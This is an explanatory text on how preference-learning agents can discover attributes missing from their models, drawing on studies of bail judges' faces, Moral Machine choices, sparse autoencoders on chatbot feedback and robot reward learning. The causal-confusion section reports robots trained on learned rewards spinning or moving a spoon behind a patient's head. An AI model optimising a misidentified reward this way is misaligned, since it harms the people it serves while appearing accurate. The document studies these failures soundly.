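2. Starting from a synthetic face, they altered it in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention, keeping to images that the generator could produce. Without that restriction, the result stops looking like a face. In one example the two ends of the range had predicted chances of 13 and 41 per cent.
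3. They showed 54 people 50 pairs of altered faces each, and paid them for guessing which defendant would be detained. People did little better than chance at first, but they learned the right answer after each pair and reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs.
4. They asked the same people to describe the difference in their own words, and three research assistants sorted the descriptions into groups. Nearly 40 per cent of people had described how well groomed the defendant looked.
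5. They asked 343 other people to rate the real photographs for grooming. Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of detention, so people had described something that the network was really using.

Altered faces are easier to learn from than real ones because two real faces differ in many ways unrelated to detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the difference because they might have read their own ideas into the images, as people do with ink blots. They also tested the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. People picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time, and 81.5 per cent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

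To find another attribute, they trained a new predictor on pairs of detained and released defendants who matched on grooming and skin tone, so that it could not use either to tell them apart. When they repeated the procedure with 52 people, about 22 per cent of the comments described how heavy or full the face looked.

#### How much the two attributes explain

Both attributes predicted judges' decisions. Detention was 2.0 percentage points less common for each standard deviation increase in grooming, and 2.8 points less common for each standard deviation increase in facial heaviness. When the researchers held the other attributes constant, the effect of a heavy face hardly changed, but the effect of grooming halved and was only marginally significant. The main findings were similar in about 19,000 cases that the researchers had set aside until a journal accepted the paper.

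The attributes seem to have been new to experts too. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, race was the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned. These staff predicted detention from photographs about as well as the network did. But their guesses and the network's predictions together explained slightly more than the sum of what each explained alone, so the staff and the network probably relied on different things in the face.

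Most of the variation in the network's predictions is still unexplained. The known attributes and people's guesses explained 22 per cent of it, and adding the two new attributes raised this only to 27 per cent. In principle the researchers could have looked for more attributes, but each round requires pairs of defendants who match on more attributes, and they don't know how many rounds they could run before suitable pairs ran out.

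A climate agent could use the same procedure if it had pictures of how a town would look under each plan. It would alter a picture until the predicted vote changed, and if the prediction depended on the sky, the sky would fade from blue to white. Residents could easily say what had changed. But the image generator can vary only what it has learned to generate. If every picture in its training data had a blue sky, it would probably never produce a white one.

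#### An influence that judges may not endorse

Judges may treat a scruffy appearance as a sign of risk, or it may affect them without their wanting it to, so the result doesn't show that they want to jail people who look scruffy. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested the first possibility by comparing how strongly judges respond to risk and to the face. Detention rises by 0.610 percentage points with each one-point rise in predicted rearrest, and by 0.696 points with each one-point rise in the network's face-based prediction. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, they would have to treat a one-point rise in the face-based prediction as a rise of about 1.14 points (0.696/0.610) in rearrest risk.

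Among released defendants, it was worth only 0.61 points. Nobody can observe rearrests among jailed defendants, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong for them as for released defendants to make up the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making an error. An agent that added grooming to the judges' utility function would therefore repeat that error for them, more consistently than they do. The procedure finds an influence on people's choices, but the agent still needs normative assumptions to decide whether that influence is a preference.

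### Separating the pattern from the noise

A simpler way to look for a missing attribute is to examine the choices that the known attributes predict worst. Unfortunately, when people choose noisily, many of the worst predictions are just bad luck. Let y be a person's choice, g the prediction from known attributes, and f the true probability of the choice. The average squared error is then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

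where σ² is the variance of the noise. In the two-plan example, g is always one half, while f is 0.731 when the sky stays blue and 0.269 when it turns white. The first term on the right is 0.053 and the noise is 0.197, so only about a fifth of the error comes from the sky. Individual plans can mislead the agent as well. If a thousand plans leave the sky blue and each receives ten votes, five or six of them will get three votes or fewer by chance, and will look like plans that residents object to.

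*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compares a simple model with a neural network's predictions rather than with the choices themselves. The network learns from all the choices at once, so one odd result has little effect on its predictions. The method concentrates on errors that a model could have avoided, which is what "regret" means in the title. It works only when the network's own errors are small compared with the noise in the choices, which requires a great deal of data. As a rough test of this, Agrawal and colleagues relied on the network once it predicted better than the simple model.

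They used 15.2 million decisions about groups of pedestrians from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people how a self-driving car should act when it has to kill one of two groups. The simple model's inputs were the number of each of 20 kinds of character in a group (girls, doctors, dogs and so on), whether saving the group required the car to swerve, and whether the group was crossing illegally. It gave each input a weight and applied the noisy-choice model. The network took the same inputs but could combine them in any way, so anything the simple model missed had to be some combination of those inputs.

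#### The same data with and without the noise

The simple model's largest error on the raw data involved a car heading towards four humans, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The simple model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent of people chose this, so the data for this one are almost certainly wrong. Agrawal and colleagues call it noise, but chance variation among 649 answers could not produce such a large gap, and a recording fault seems more likely. Either way, anyone who started from this error would have tried to explain a preference that people don't have.

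The cases where the simple model disagreed most with the network made more sense. In these, the car was heading towards a human crossing illegally and could swerve to hit an animal crossing legally. In one case, 30 per cent of people let the car kill the human. The network predicted 27 per cent and the simple model predicted 70. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. People seemed to follow a rule that humans come first whatever the other circumstances, so the researchers added that rule as a new attribute.

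Further down the list they found that people favoured the young over the old by more than the simple model predicted. Both contrasts were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had deliberately varied, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the simple model, retrained it and looked for new disagreements. In the second round they added attributes for pregnant women and doctors, among others. In the third and fourth they added combinations of two and three attributes, such as a car heading towards humans who are crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals.

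After four rounds, the added attributes had raised the simple model's AUC from 0.814 to 0.830, closing 84 per cent of the gap to the network's 0.833. Both models were 76.8 per cent accurate. The improvement was small in absolute terms because the simple model had started with 94 per cent of the network's advantage over guessing.

#### Testing the new attributes on new people

With so many decisions and possible combinations, some of the patterns could still have been due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues chose three and tested each in a new experiment, registering their predictions beforehand.

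One concerned criminals. The rule that humans come before animals had made the simple model worse at predicting choices between criminals and animals, which suggested that people did not fully apply the rule to criminals. In the new experiment, people chose between a dog and one of four kinds of human. They saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than the others, and all 18 comparisons were significant.

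In another experiment, people seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally when the children were alone but not when an adult was with them. Three of the four effects that the researchers predicted were significant, and so was one of the eight comparisons in which they predicted no effect. In the last experiment, it was unclear whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. When the car was already heading towards the pedestrians, people gave less benefit of the doubt to those they valued less. All eight of the researchers' predictions were correct.

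The researchers used the network only to find where the simple model was wrong. They grouped the errors, decided what each group had in common, named it and chose when to stop. They consider this human step useful because it can keep out accidental patterns, and give the example of networks that learned to recognise the hospital a medical image came from instead of the disease. But researchers who name patterns may see what they expect to see, which is what Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to avoid. The new experiments are a good safeguard against this, since new participants could easily have contradicted the researchers.

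### Recurring differences between written answers

Developers who train chatbots on people's choices between answers also want to know which attributes influenced those choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven collections of such choices. The only attribute they specified in advance was length, because people are known to favour answers of a certain length in many collections.

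They found the others with a sparse autoencoder. An embedding model first turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a new list, x, that represents how the two answers differ, although the separate numbers in x mean nothing to a reader. An autoencoder is a small neural network that converts x into another list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from f. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) writes the conversion as

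f = ReLU(Wx + b)

The network learns W and b during training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. "Sparse" means that most of the numbers in f have to be zero. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 numbers and used a version of the method that keeps only the largest, so about four are active for a typical pair. With so few, the network does best if it uses each one for a difference that occurs in many pairs, such as one answer having emojis when the other has none. Each of the 32 numbers is then a latent attribute. Unlike the unnamed marks that Görür and colleagues inferred from choices alone, it can also be calculated for answers that nobody has compared yet.

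The autoencoder doesn't use people's choices at all. Those come in only at the end of the procedure:

1. Train the autoencoder on the differences between answers.
2. For each latent attribute, give a language model (GPT-5) five pairs in which the attribute is strong, and ask what distinguishes the answers.
3. Have a smaller language model apply that description to 300 other pairs, and discard the description if the results don't correlate significantly with the attribute.
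4. Estimate how much each remaining attribute affects people's choices, holding length constant.

Some of the results were familiar, such as a preference for direct answers and for headings and lists, but others were more surprising. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answers were often unsafe. They then reversed people's choices in the thousand comparisons where this attribute was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25, and its other abilities did not get measurably worse. This is good evidence that those comparisons had caused much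 of the poor safety score.

The 32 attributes predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text, so they captured about two thirds of the predictable signal. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses a similar method on six collections, reports that between 5 and 10 named concepts account for much of the signal. An agent that began with only a weight on length could learn a great deal this way. But the uncaptured third could include something that matters a lot to people in a few unusual cases.

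### What the records already contained

Ludwig and Mullainathan could identify grooming as an attribute because they had included photographs in their data. The data did not include what police, lawyers and relatives said at the hearings, so altering faces could not have revealed a judge's reaction to a mother's testimony. The Moral Machine left even less room for finding an unanticipated attribute, because its designers had chosen every character and deliberately varied six contrasts. The most important attributes Agrawal and colleagues recovered were therefore already in the experiment's design.

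Movva and colleagues show how much the preferences people can reveal depend on the options they are given. Two of their datasets gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four answers with diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or environmental issues. People comparing answers in PRISM may have cared just as much about those subjects, but they had less opportunity to show it.

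An attribute can also be lost when a program converts the records into numbers. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because embeddings probably don't encode whether an answer is correct. If so, an autoencoder trained on those embeddings could not have found a preference for correct answers, even though a reader able to check the answers could have. Even on the questions they kept, the 32 attributes captured 84 per cent of the signal in the embeddings but only 67 per cent of the signal available to the reward model. The embeddings had therefore lost roughly a fifth of the signal available to the reward model.

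The written plans in the climate example might mention reflective particles but not the colour of the sky. An autoencoder could then find an attribute for the particles, but not a separate one for the sky. A language model asked to name that attribute might supply the missing fact, that such particles whiten the sky, from its training. In the other studies, the people who named the difference had to supply such facts.

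### Who supplies the name

Language models now do much of the naming. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies an autoencoder to a reward model and finds too many latent attributes to name by hand. For each attribute, it collects texts in which the attribute is active and has GPT-4o describe what they share. GPT-4o described one attribute as relating to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another as relating to calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning.

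A language model can also propose attributes without an autoencoder. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language that explains a set of human comparisons. A language model reads the comparisons and proposes principles. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them on the comparisons and discards those that do badly. It then scores the list by agreement, the percentage of comparisons in which a language model following the list makes the same choice as the person. A limit on the number of principles stops the list from restating the data.

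This helps an agent with a missing attribute because every candidate has a name from the start, but the method can only find attributes that the language model proposes. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and that inverse constitutional AI missed important ones, including the unsafe preferences on LMArena. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result is plausible. A language model asked for reasons to prefer an answer may not propose "it complied with a toxic request", whereas an autoencoder finds any difference that is common enough.

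#### When a plausible name is wrong

Most of these checks test whether a name is better than nothing, so it is hard to say how often a name is wrong. Movva and colleagues compared each description with 300 pairs and required only a statistically significant correlation. If they corrected for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 would have been enough, and a description that weak would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in its attribute. Many of the descriptions may have done much better, but the researchers call them "only a starting point".

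The researchers also used written explanations that some people had given for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the attributes active in that pair. This is encouraging because the autoencoder had never used the explanations. But when the researchers substituted four inactive attributes, the language model still found a match 33.3 per cent of the time, so a description may fit someone's stated reason by chance. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the descriptions they examined interpretable and 41 of them helpful, though an interpretable description can still be wrong.

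Sometimes the names don't obviously fit the preference they are supposed to explain. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out the latent attributes in a language model that best separate true answers from false ones. Of the top ten, four had names directly related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". The other six might have poor names, or they might reflect something that happened to correlate with truth in those examples, and we can't determine which from the names alone.

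Even an accurate description of an attribute can suggest the wrong preference. In the Community Alignment data, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising sustainability and environmentally friendly options were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. People probably disliked irrelevant answers, which in this collection were often about sustainability. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75 per cent of the people described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The description correctly identified what the answers contained, so comparing it with more answers would not have exposed this misinterpretation. A value-learning agent that took the description literally could conclude that people want it to ignore the environment.

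The climate agent could easily make the same mistake. If its autoencoder finds an attribute shared by the particle plans that residents reject, a language model might name it "relies on untested technology" when residents actually object to the white sky. Votes on plans with both properties would not expose the error.

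## Telling the new attribute from others that vary with it

The plans that residents reject often share more than one attribute. Suppose reflective particles also cause a haze near the ground that harms people's breathing. Residents vote against these plans 73 per cent of the time, but this rate doesn't show whether they object to the white sky or to the haze.

If the two always occur together, no number of votes can answer this. Let s be 1 if plan A whitens the sky and 0 if it doesn't, let h be 1 if A causes haze and 0 if it doesn't, and let wₛ and wₕ be the weights that residents give them. A's advantage over B is then

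1 + wₛs + wₕh

When s always equals h, this becomes 1 + (wₛ + wₕ)s, so the votes depend only on the sum of the two weights. The agent can learn that the sum is −2, but weights of −2 and 0, 0 and −2, −1 and −1, or 3 and −5 all predict the same votes. The sum is identifiable, meaning that enough votes would determine it, but the separate weights are not.

This does no harm as long as every plan has both effects or neither, because the agent needs only the sum to score such plans. But suppose someone invents a particle that whitens the sky without causing haze, and a plan that uses it is better than B by 1.5 on cost and cooling. Many methods penalize large weights, so the agent may have divided the −2 equally. It then scores the new plan at +0.5 and recommends it. If residents care only about the sky, the plan leaves them worse off by 0.5. An agent whose original list included breathing but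 not the sky would attribute the whole −2 to the haze and score the plan at +1.5. It would also have a reason to look for such particles, since removing the haze would seem to remove everything residents dislike.

### How many choices the agent needs

The agent can tell the two weights apart only from choices involving plans that have one effect without the other. Suppose that such plans appear in 5 per cent of the pairs it observes, and that it starts with even odds on two hypotheses. Either residents give the white sky a weight of −2 and don't mind haze, or the reverse. When A whitens the sky without causing haze, residents will choose A with probability 0.269 under the first hypothesis and 0.731 under the second. As with the ten versions of A, each vote for B multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 2.72, and each vote for A divides them by 2.72.

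We can measure this evidence in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Each vote is worth exactly 1 nat, for or against. If residents really do mind the sky, a vote provides on average

0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × (−1) = 0.462 nats

Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence, so the agent needs about 3/0.462 = 6.5 votes of this kind. If it can choose the pairs, about seven are enough. If it has to wait for suitable pairs to turn up, it must observe about 6.5/0.05 = 130 pairs, because only 5 per cent are suitable and the two hypotheses predict the same votes on the rest.

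These figures are averages, and seven votes will reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the sky only about 72 per cent of the time. The agent could instead keep asking until one hypothesis is three votes ahead. This takes about six votes on average, and the agent will choose the wrong hypothesis about 5 per cent of the time.

The agent could distinguish the two explanations with even fewer votes by offering two plans with the same cost and cooling, one with a white sky and no haze and the other with a blue sky and haze. Residents would choose the first plan 12 per cent of the time if they mind only the sky and 88 per cent of the time if they mind only the haze. Two votes for the same plan would give odds of 55 to 1 in favour of the corresponding explanation.

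Residents may mind both the white sky and the haze. If each has a weight of −1, they will choose A half the time when it has only one of the effects. Telling this case from a weight of −2 on the sky alone, with odds of 20 to 1, takes about 27 votes on chosen pairs instead of seven, because the predicted votes are more alike. To estimate the weight on the sky to within half a unit, with 95 per cent confidence, the agent would need about 80 votes. That is still a small number for an agent that can ask, but one that can only watch would have to see votes on about 1,600 pairs to get 80 informative ones, or more if only some of the informative pairs have a white sky without haze.

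### What people pay for a clear view

Economists have had the same difficulty with real skies. Fine particles both shorten the view and damage people's lungs, so places with long views tend to have healthier air. To find out what people pay for each, economists use hedonic studies, which treat a house's price as the combined value of its attributes and infer each attribute's value from many sales.

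Trijonis, Thayer and colleagues (1985), in *Air Quality Benefit Analysis for Los Angeles and San Francisco*, used housing values and visibility to value cleaner air in the two cities. Beron, Murdoch and Thayer (2001), in *The Benefits of Visibility Improvement*, matched house sales around Los Angeles from 1980 to 1995 with records of visibility, other measures of air pollution and other characteristics. They found that house prices reflected differences in visibility. People's purchases therefore contain some evidence of how they value what they see overhead or in the distance, and an agent that had never heard of visibility might have found a residual in these prices.

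It would have been harder to tell what the residual was. If the correlation between visibility and another measure of pollution is r, an economist needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many sales to estimate the value of either as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.95, that is about ten times as many. *The Economics of Eyesores*, a paper on the cost of ugly surroundings, acknowledges that aesthetic costs are difficult to isolate in hedonic studies of air pollutants.

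Buyers can see haze but not most of the damage it does, so they may judge how healthy the air is by how far they can see. A buyer who cares only about her lungs would then pay more for a house with a clear view, even if instruments showed the same pollution everywhere. The value economists assign to the view would partly reflect her concern for her health, and data from more sales would not fix this.

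Researchers can ask about the view separately in surveys by telling people to suppose that nothing else would change. When *The Economics of Eyesores* appeared, most estimates of the value of visibility came from surveys. The paper warns that these estimates may be too high because people don't always think about what they can afford. But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2018) reports that in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, survey answers implied benefits from cleaner air about half as large as those implied by property values.

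The house prices may have overstated the value of clean air, since neighbourhoods with clean air often have other advantages, or people may have understated what they would pay. Either way, that survey asked about air quality in general, so we can't tell from the gap how much of either figure was for the view. To find out, an agent would have to ask people to choose between clearer and hazier air that was equally healthy, and they would have to believe that it was.

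### Accurate predictions from the wrong attribute

An agent can predict people's choices almost perfectly while relying on an attribute that only accompanies the one causing those choices. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, and nothing in those games would correct the mistake.

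In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage this does. They simulated three robot tasks, each with a known true reward, and used that reward to generate 52,326 comparisons between pairs of movements. A neural network learned a reward from the comparisons, and the robot then learned to maximise it. The table compares this robot with one trained on the true reward. All figures are percentages.

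| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High speeds were slightly correlated with high rewards in the training data, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed, and the robot increased its learned reward by spinning faster than in any of the examples. In the feeding robot's training data, the spoon mostly approached the mouth from the front. The robot's network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than a shorter distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head.

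The usual check, predicting new choices, would not have revealed these problems, because the new comparisons came from the same kinds of movement as the old ones. In one case reported by Tien and colleagues, a reward model that was 99.5 per cent accurate on such comparisons produced worse behaviour than one that was 98.5 per cent accurate. A climate agent that attributes the votes to haze would pass the same check as long as nearly all the plans had both effects.

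In another of their experiments, which is closer to the case of the missing sky, they left the pieces of food out of the input to the feeding robot's reward model, although the comparisons still depended on whether the food reached the patient. The robot succeeded only 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent when the input included the food. It brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had given too much weight to the spoon's position, which was in its input, and some weight to an irrelevant joint angle.

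A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without seeing the food. It therefore had enough information to do the task, but not enough to learn from comparisons what the task was. This result is discouraging for an agent with no record of the sky, and Tien and colleagues call unobserved causes an open challenge.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching robot a great deal, but someone must know which inputs are irrelevant. It did not help the feeding robot, whose main mistake involved a relevant input. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people for more comparisons during learning, so that the agent can test its reward on the behaviour that the reward encourages. For the climate agent, this would mean showing residents the plan with the white sky and no haze before carrying it out.

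### Teaching the attribute directly

People can separate correlated attributes for the agent if they know which one they care about. Feature expansive reward learning, which Bobu and colleagues developed in 2020 for a robot arm carrying a cup, relies on this. When a person's push gives a low estimate of β, meaning that the attributes the robot knows explain the push poorly, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing attribute.

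A person teaches the robot a new attribute with feature traces. To teach closeness to a laptop, she puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the attribute is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from different heights. A neural network then learns a function φ that gives each state of the robot a value between 0 and 1.

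The network never receives the correct values, only their order. The researchers apply the noisy-choice model to this order, with φ in place of utility and β at 1, which gives P(s over s′), the probability that state s has more of the attribute than state s′. Training changes φ to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −Σ ln P(s over s′) − ½ Σ ln [P(t over t′) × P(t′ over t)]

The first sum runs over all pairs of states in the same trace, where s comes before s′, and it grows if the attribute seems to increase as the person moves away. The second sum runs over pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces. It is smallest when both states in a pair have the same value, which puts every trace on the same scale. A trace of 39 states, the average in one experiment, contains 741 ordered pairs. Ten traces provide about 7,400 comparisons, which explains how the network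 can learn from so few traces.

The robot adds φ to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it couldn't explain:

new weight = old weight − α × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path))

Φ is the total amount of the attribute along a path, the weights are penalties, and α controls how much they change. If the push reduces total closeness to the laptop from 8 to 3 and α is 0.1, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.5. The robot then plans a new path.

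#### Too many ways to describe an arm

Traces don't entirely remove the problem of correlated attributes. The network took 27 numbers as input, three coordinates for each of the robot's seven joints and for each of two objects in the scene. The joints of an arm move together, so several of these numbers can seem to explain the same trace. Bobu and colleagues originally wanted to add nine numbers for the hand's orientation, but found that spurious correlations made it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together. In their main tests, they gave the network only the positions or only the orientation, depending on the attribute.

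They also tried to automate this choice. Their program used half of the traces to train one network on each kind of input, tested both networks on the other half and kept the better one. It chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and learning became worse when it chose wrongly. The most complicated attribute involved avoiding two objects and, to a lesser extent, the space between them. The network learned only the general shape of this attribute from all 27 numbers, but it also learned the details when given just the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects.

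A climate agent would have far more than 27 numbers to choose from. If residents taught it about the sky by arranging pictures from white to blue, and the air also became clearer in every series, it might learn haze instead of colour. They would also need series in which only the colour changed. Similarly, the person with the robot has to start from different heights so that the network doesn't confuse closeness with height.

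#### Traces compared with demonstrations

In three tasks, the researchers compared this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations of the whole task. The missing attribute was closeness to a laptop in the first, distance from the table in the second, and closeness to a person in the third, where the robot had to keep further away in front of the person than to the side. In each task, the robot already knew one relevant attribute and one irrelevant attribute (whether the cup was upright).

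Both methods used up to ten examples, and the demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 states. Even so, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward with every amount of data (p < 0.0001). It improved with more traces, whereas the reward learned from demonstrations did not consistently improve with more data. Paths planned with the reward learned from traces also scored better on the true reward for 100 random pairs of starting points and destinations.

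Part of this advantage probably comes from the bad states in the traces, which a person demonstrating the whole task would mostly avoid. But it also depends on the teacher knowing what the missing attribute is, and in these tests the teacher was an expert who knew how the algorithm worked.

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people who hadn't used the method to teach the same three attributes. Because of the COVID pandemic, participants used a cursor to move a simulated arm. Each person practised on another attribute and then gave ten traces for each of the three. The attributes they taught were much closer to the true ones than untrained networks were, and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = 0.096), though with only 12 people a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Rewards built from the participants' attributes were more accurate than rewards learned from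 expert demonstrations on the physical robot (p < 0.0001), although experts supplied the corrections that set the weights.

The main limitation is that the researchers told people which attributes to teach. They described each one and showed a three-dimensional picture of it in the practice task. The study therefore shows that people can communicate an attribute they already have in mind. It did not test whether someone who pushes a robot away because its movement bothers her can work out what bothers her and then teach it. All 12 participants had a technical background, and 11 were men.

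### Letting the robot ask

More recent methods use language to find out what a robot has missed. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) give a language model two paths, one demonstrated by a person and the other planned by the robot with its current reward. The model proposes one attribute that explains the difference and writes a short program to measure it. The robot learns new weights, plans another path and repeats the process if it still doesn't behave as the person did.

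This seems to help most when the attribute is familiar. When the researchers moved the laptop to a new place on the table, the robot's paths scored 0.93, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A network that learned from the raw coordinates scored 0.38, the same as choosing a path at random. For distance from a person, though, the new method scored only 0.53, no better than a language model that had proposed both the attributes and their weights from a description of the task.

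Peng and colleagues also used the true attributes to decide when the robot had learned enough, which a real agent could not do. They acknowledge that the method works only when the language model's prior matches what the person wants. This is a serious problem when two attributes vary together. If the rejected climate plans all cause both haze and white skies, a language model may well select haze as the reason for the rejections, because health objections are more common.

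The person can reduce the ambiguity by correcting the robot in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), someone types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then adds distance from the laptop to the robot's attributes, widens it to distance from all electronic devices, and removes attributes that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl. The widening is meant to separate attributes that the correction doesn't distinguish, since avoiding the laptop and avoiding electronics look the same when the laptop is the only device on the table.

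Twelve participants rated this method higher than Peng and colleagues' method for understanding what they intended (p = 0.006). But as with the feature traces, the researchers had chosen the preference in advance, and participants saw the desired path beside the robot's own. The paper also reports that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, because it relies on the language model's common sense to interpret the correction.

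#### Indifference or inattention

A robot can also ask before anyone complains. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. They extend the noisy-choice model by giving each attribute its own β:

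P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ₁ is the amount of the first attribute along the path, θ₁ is its weight, and β₁ measures how much attention the person pays to it. The path depends on β₁ and θ₁ only through their product, so if the product is near zero, the robot can't tell whether she was indifferent to the attribute or not paying attention to it. The same problem arose in the example of the sky and the haze, except that the two quantities there were added instead of multiplied.

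The robot looks for attributes that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person that it is uncertain about one of them, and asks her to demonstrate the task again with that attribute in mind. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, rewards improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the robot named the attribute. They worsened by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. The differences are small but statistically significant. The robot always named the right attribute in this study, and participants knew all four goals of the task from the start.

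Demonstrating a task again is hard work, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, replaces further demonstrations with questions. The robot shows a person two paths and asks which is better. It chooses the pair with the greatest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the weights before the answer minus its expected uncertainty afterwards.

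We can apply this rule to the sky and the haze. If the agent begins with even odds, its uncertainty is 1 bit, the amount in one fair coin toss. It learns nothing by asking about a plan that has both effects. It gains 0.16 bits on average by asking for a comparison of B with a plan that has a white sky but no haze. It gains 0.47 bits by asking for a comparison of a white sky without haze and a blue sky with haze, so it will ask that question first.

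This requires the robot to have sensible initial beliefs, which ordinary methods take from the demonstrations, including the mistakes. Merker and colleagues keep what the demonstrations showed about well-taught attributes, but return to neutral beliefs about those the person seems to have neglected. Attributes that a language model classifies as irrelevant start with weights close to zero. The robot also explains to the person which attributes to concentrate on. In simulations with few questions, these initial beliefs beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent. In a study with real users, the initial beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further.

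The language model's judgement of relevance could be a disadvantage when an attribute is missing. If the model rates the colour of the sky as irrelevant to climate policy, the robot will start by treating a weight of zero as almost certain and will have little reason to ask about it. The explanations could also influence the answers, since a resident told to concentrate on the sky may object to a change she would otherwise hardly have noticed. The agent should therefore also ask some people without naming the attribute, and compare the answers.

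Both methods start from a list of candidate attributes. They can find a listed attribute that a person neglected to show, or correct its weight, but they cannot discover one missing from the list.

### People who cannot say what bothers them

A resident may look at a picture of her town under the particle plan and feel uneasy without knowing why, so she can't type a useful correction. She may not be able to give a feature trace either, and Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as an attribute that might be too abstract for people to teach. If the agent presses her for a reason, she may say she is worried about her health because that sounds more sensible than disliking the colour.

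She can still say which of two pictures she prefers without explaining why. The agent could show her the town under a blue sky and a white one with the same haze, then under the same sky with different amounts of haze. After a few comparisons, she may notice what the pictures she dislikes have in common, as people did with the altered faces in Ludwig and Mullainathan's study.

The agent can test many candidates this way without asking many more questions. Suppose it has eight, and exactly one of them lowers the resident's utility by 2. It can put four in one picture and the other four in the second, then divide them differently in later questions. The candidate that matters is always in one of the pictures, so each answer can provide up to 0.47 bits. Identifying one candidate in eight takes 3 bits, so the agent needs at least six or seven answers on average to be nearly certain. A thousand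 candidates take only about 10 bits, or at least 21 answers. In practice the agent would need more answers, because it can't draw a convincing picture of every combination and the resident may dislike several things at once.

The list of candidates is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of questions. Suppose glare bothers her but isn't on the list. If every white sky in the pictures also has more glare, the agent will infer from her answers that she objects to white skies. That attribute will predict all her choices so far but fail on the first plan that whitens the sky without adding glare. If glare instead varies independently of everything on the list, no candidate will predict her answers well and the estimate of β will stay low, so the agent will at least know that it has to look for another attribute.

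## When the attribute has never varied

An agent can distinguish a dislike of white skies from a dislike of haze or glare only if people have chosen between options with different skies. Suppose no plan in its records changed the sky. The weight w that residents give a white sky then cancels out of every choice. Plan A is still better than B by 1 unit on cost and cooling, so residents choose A 73 per cent of the time whether w is 0, −2 or −50. The agent's log loss is 0.582 in every case, and no model could do better. Its estimate of β is 1, and a predictor that reads the full text of the plans finds no residual. The earlier warning signs don't appear, because the agent's account of these votes is correct.

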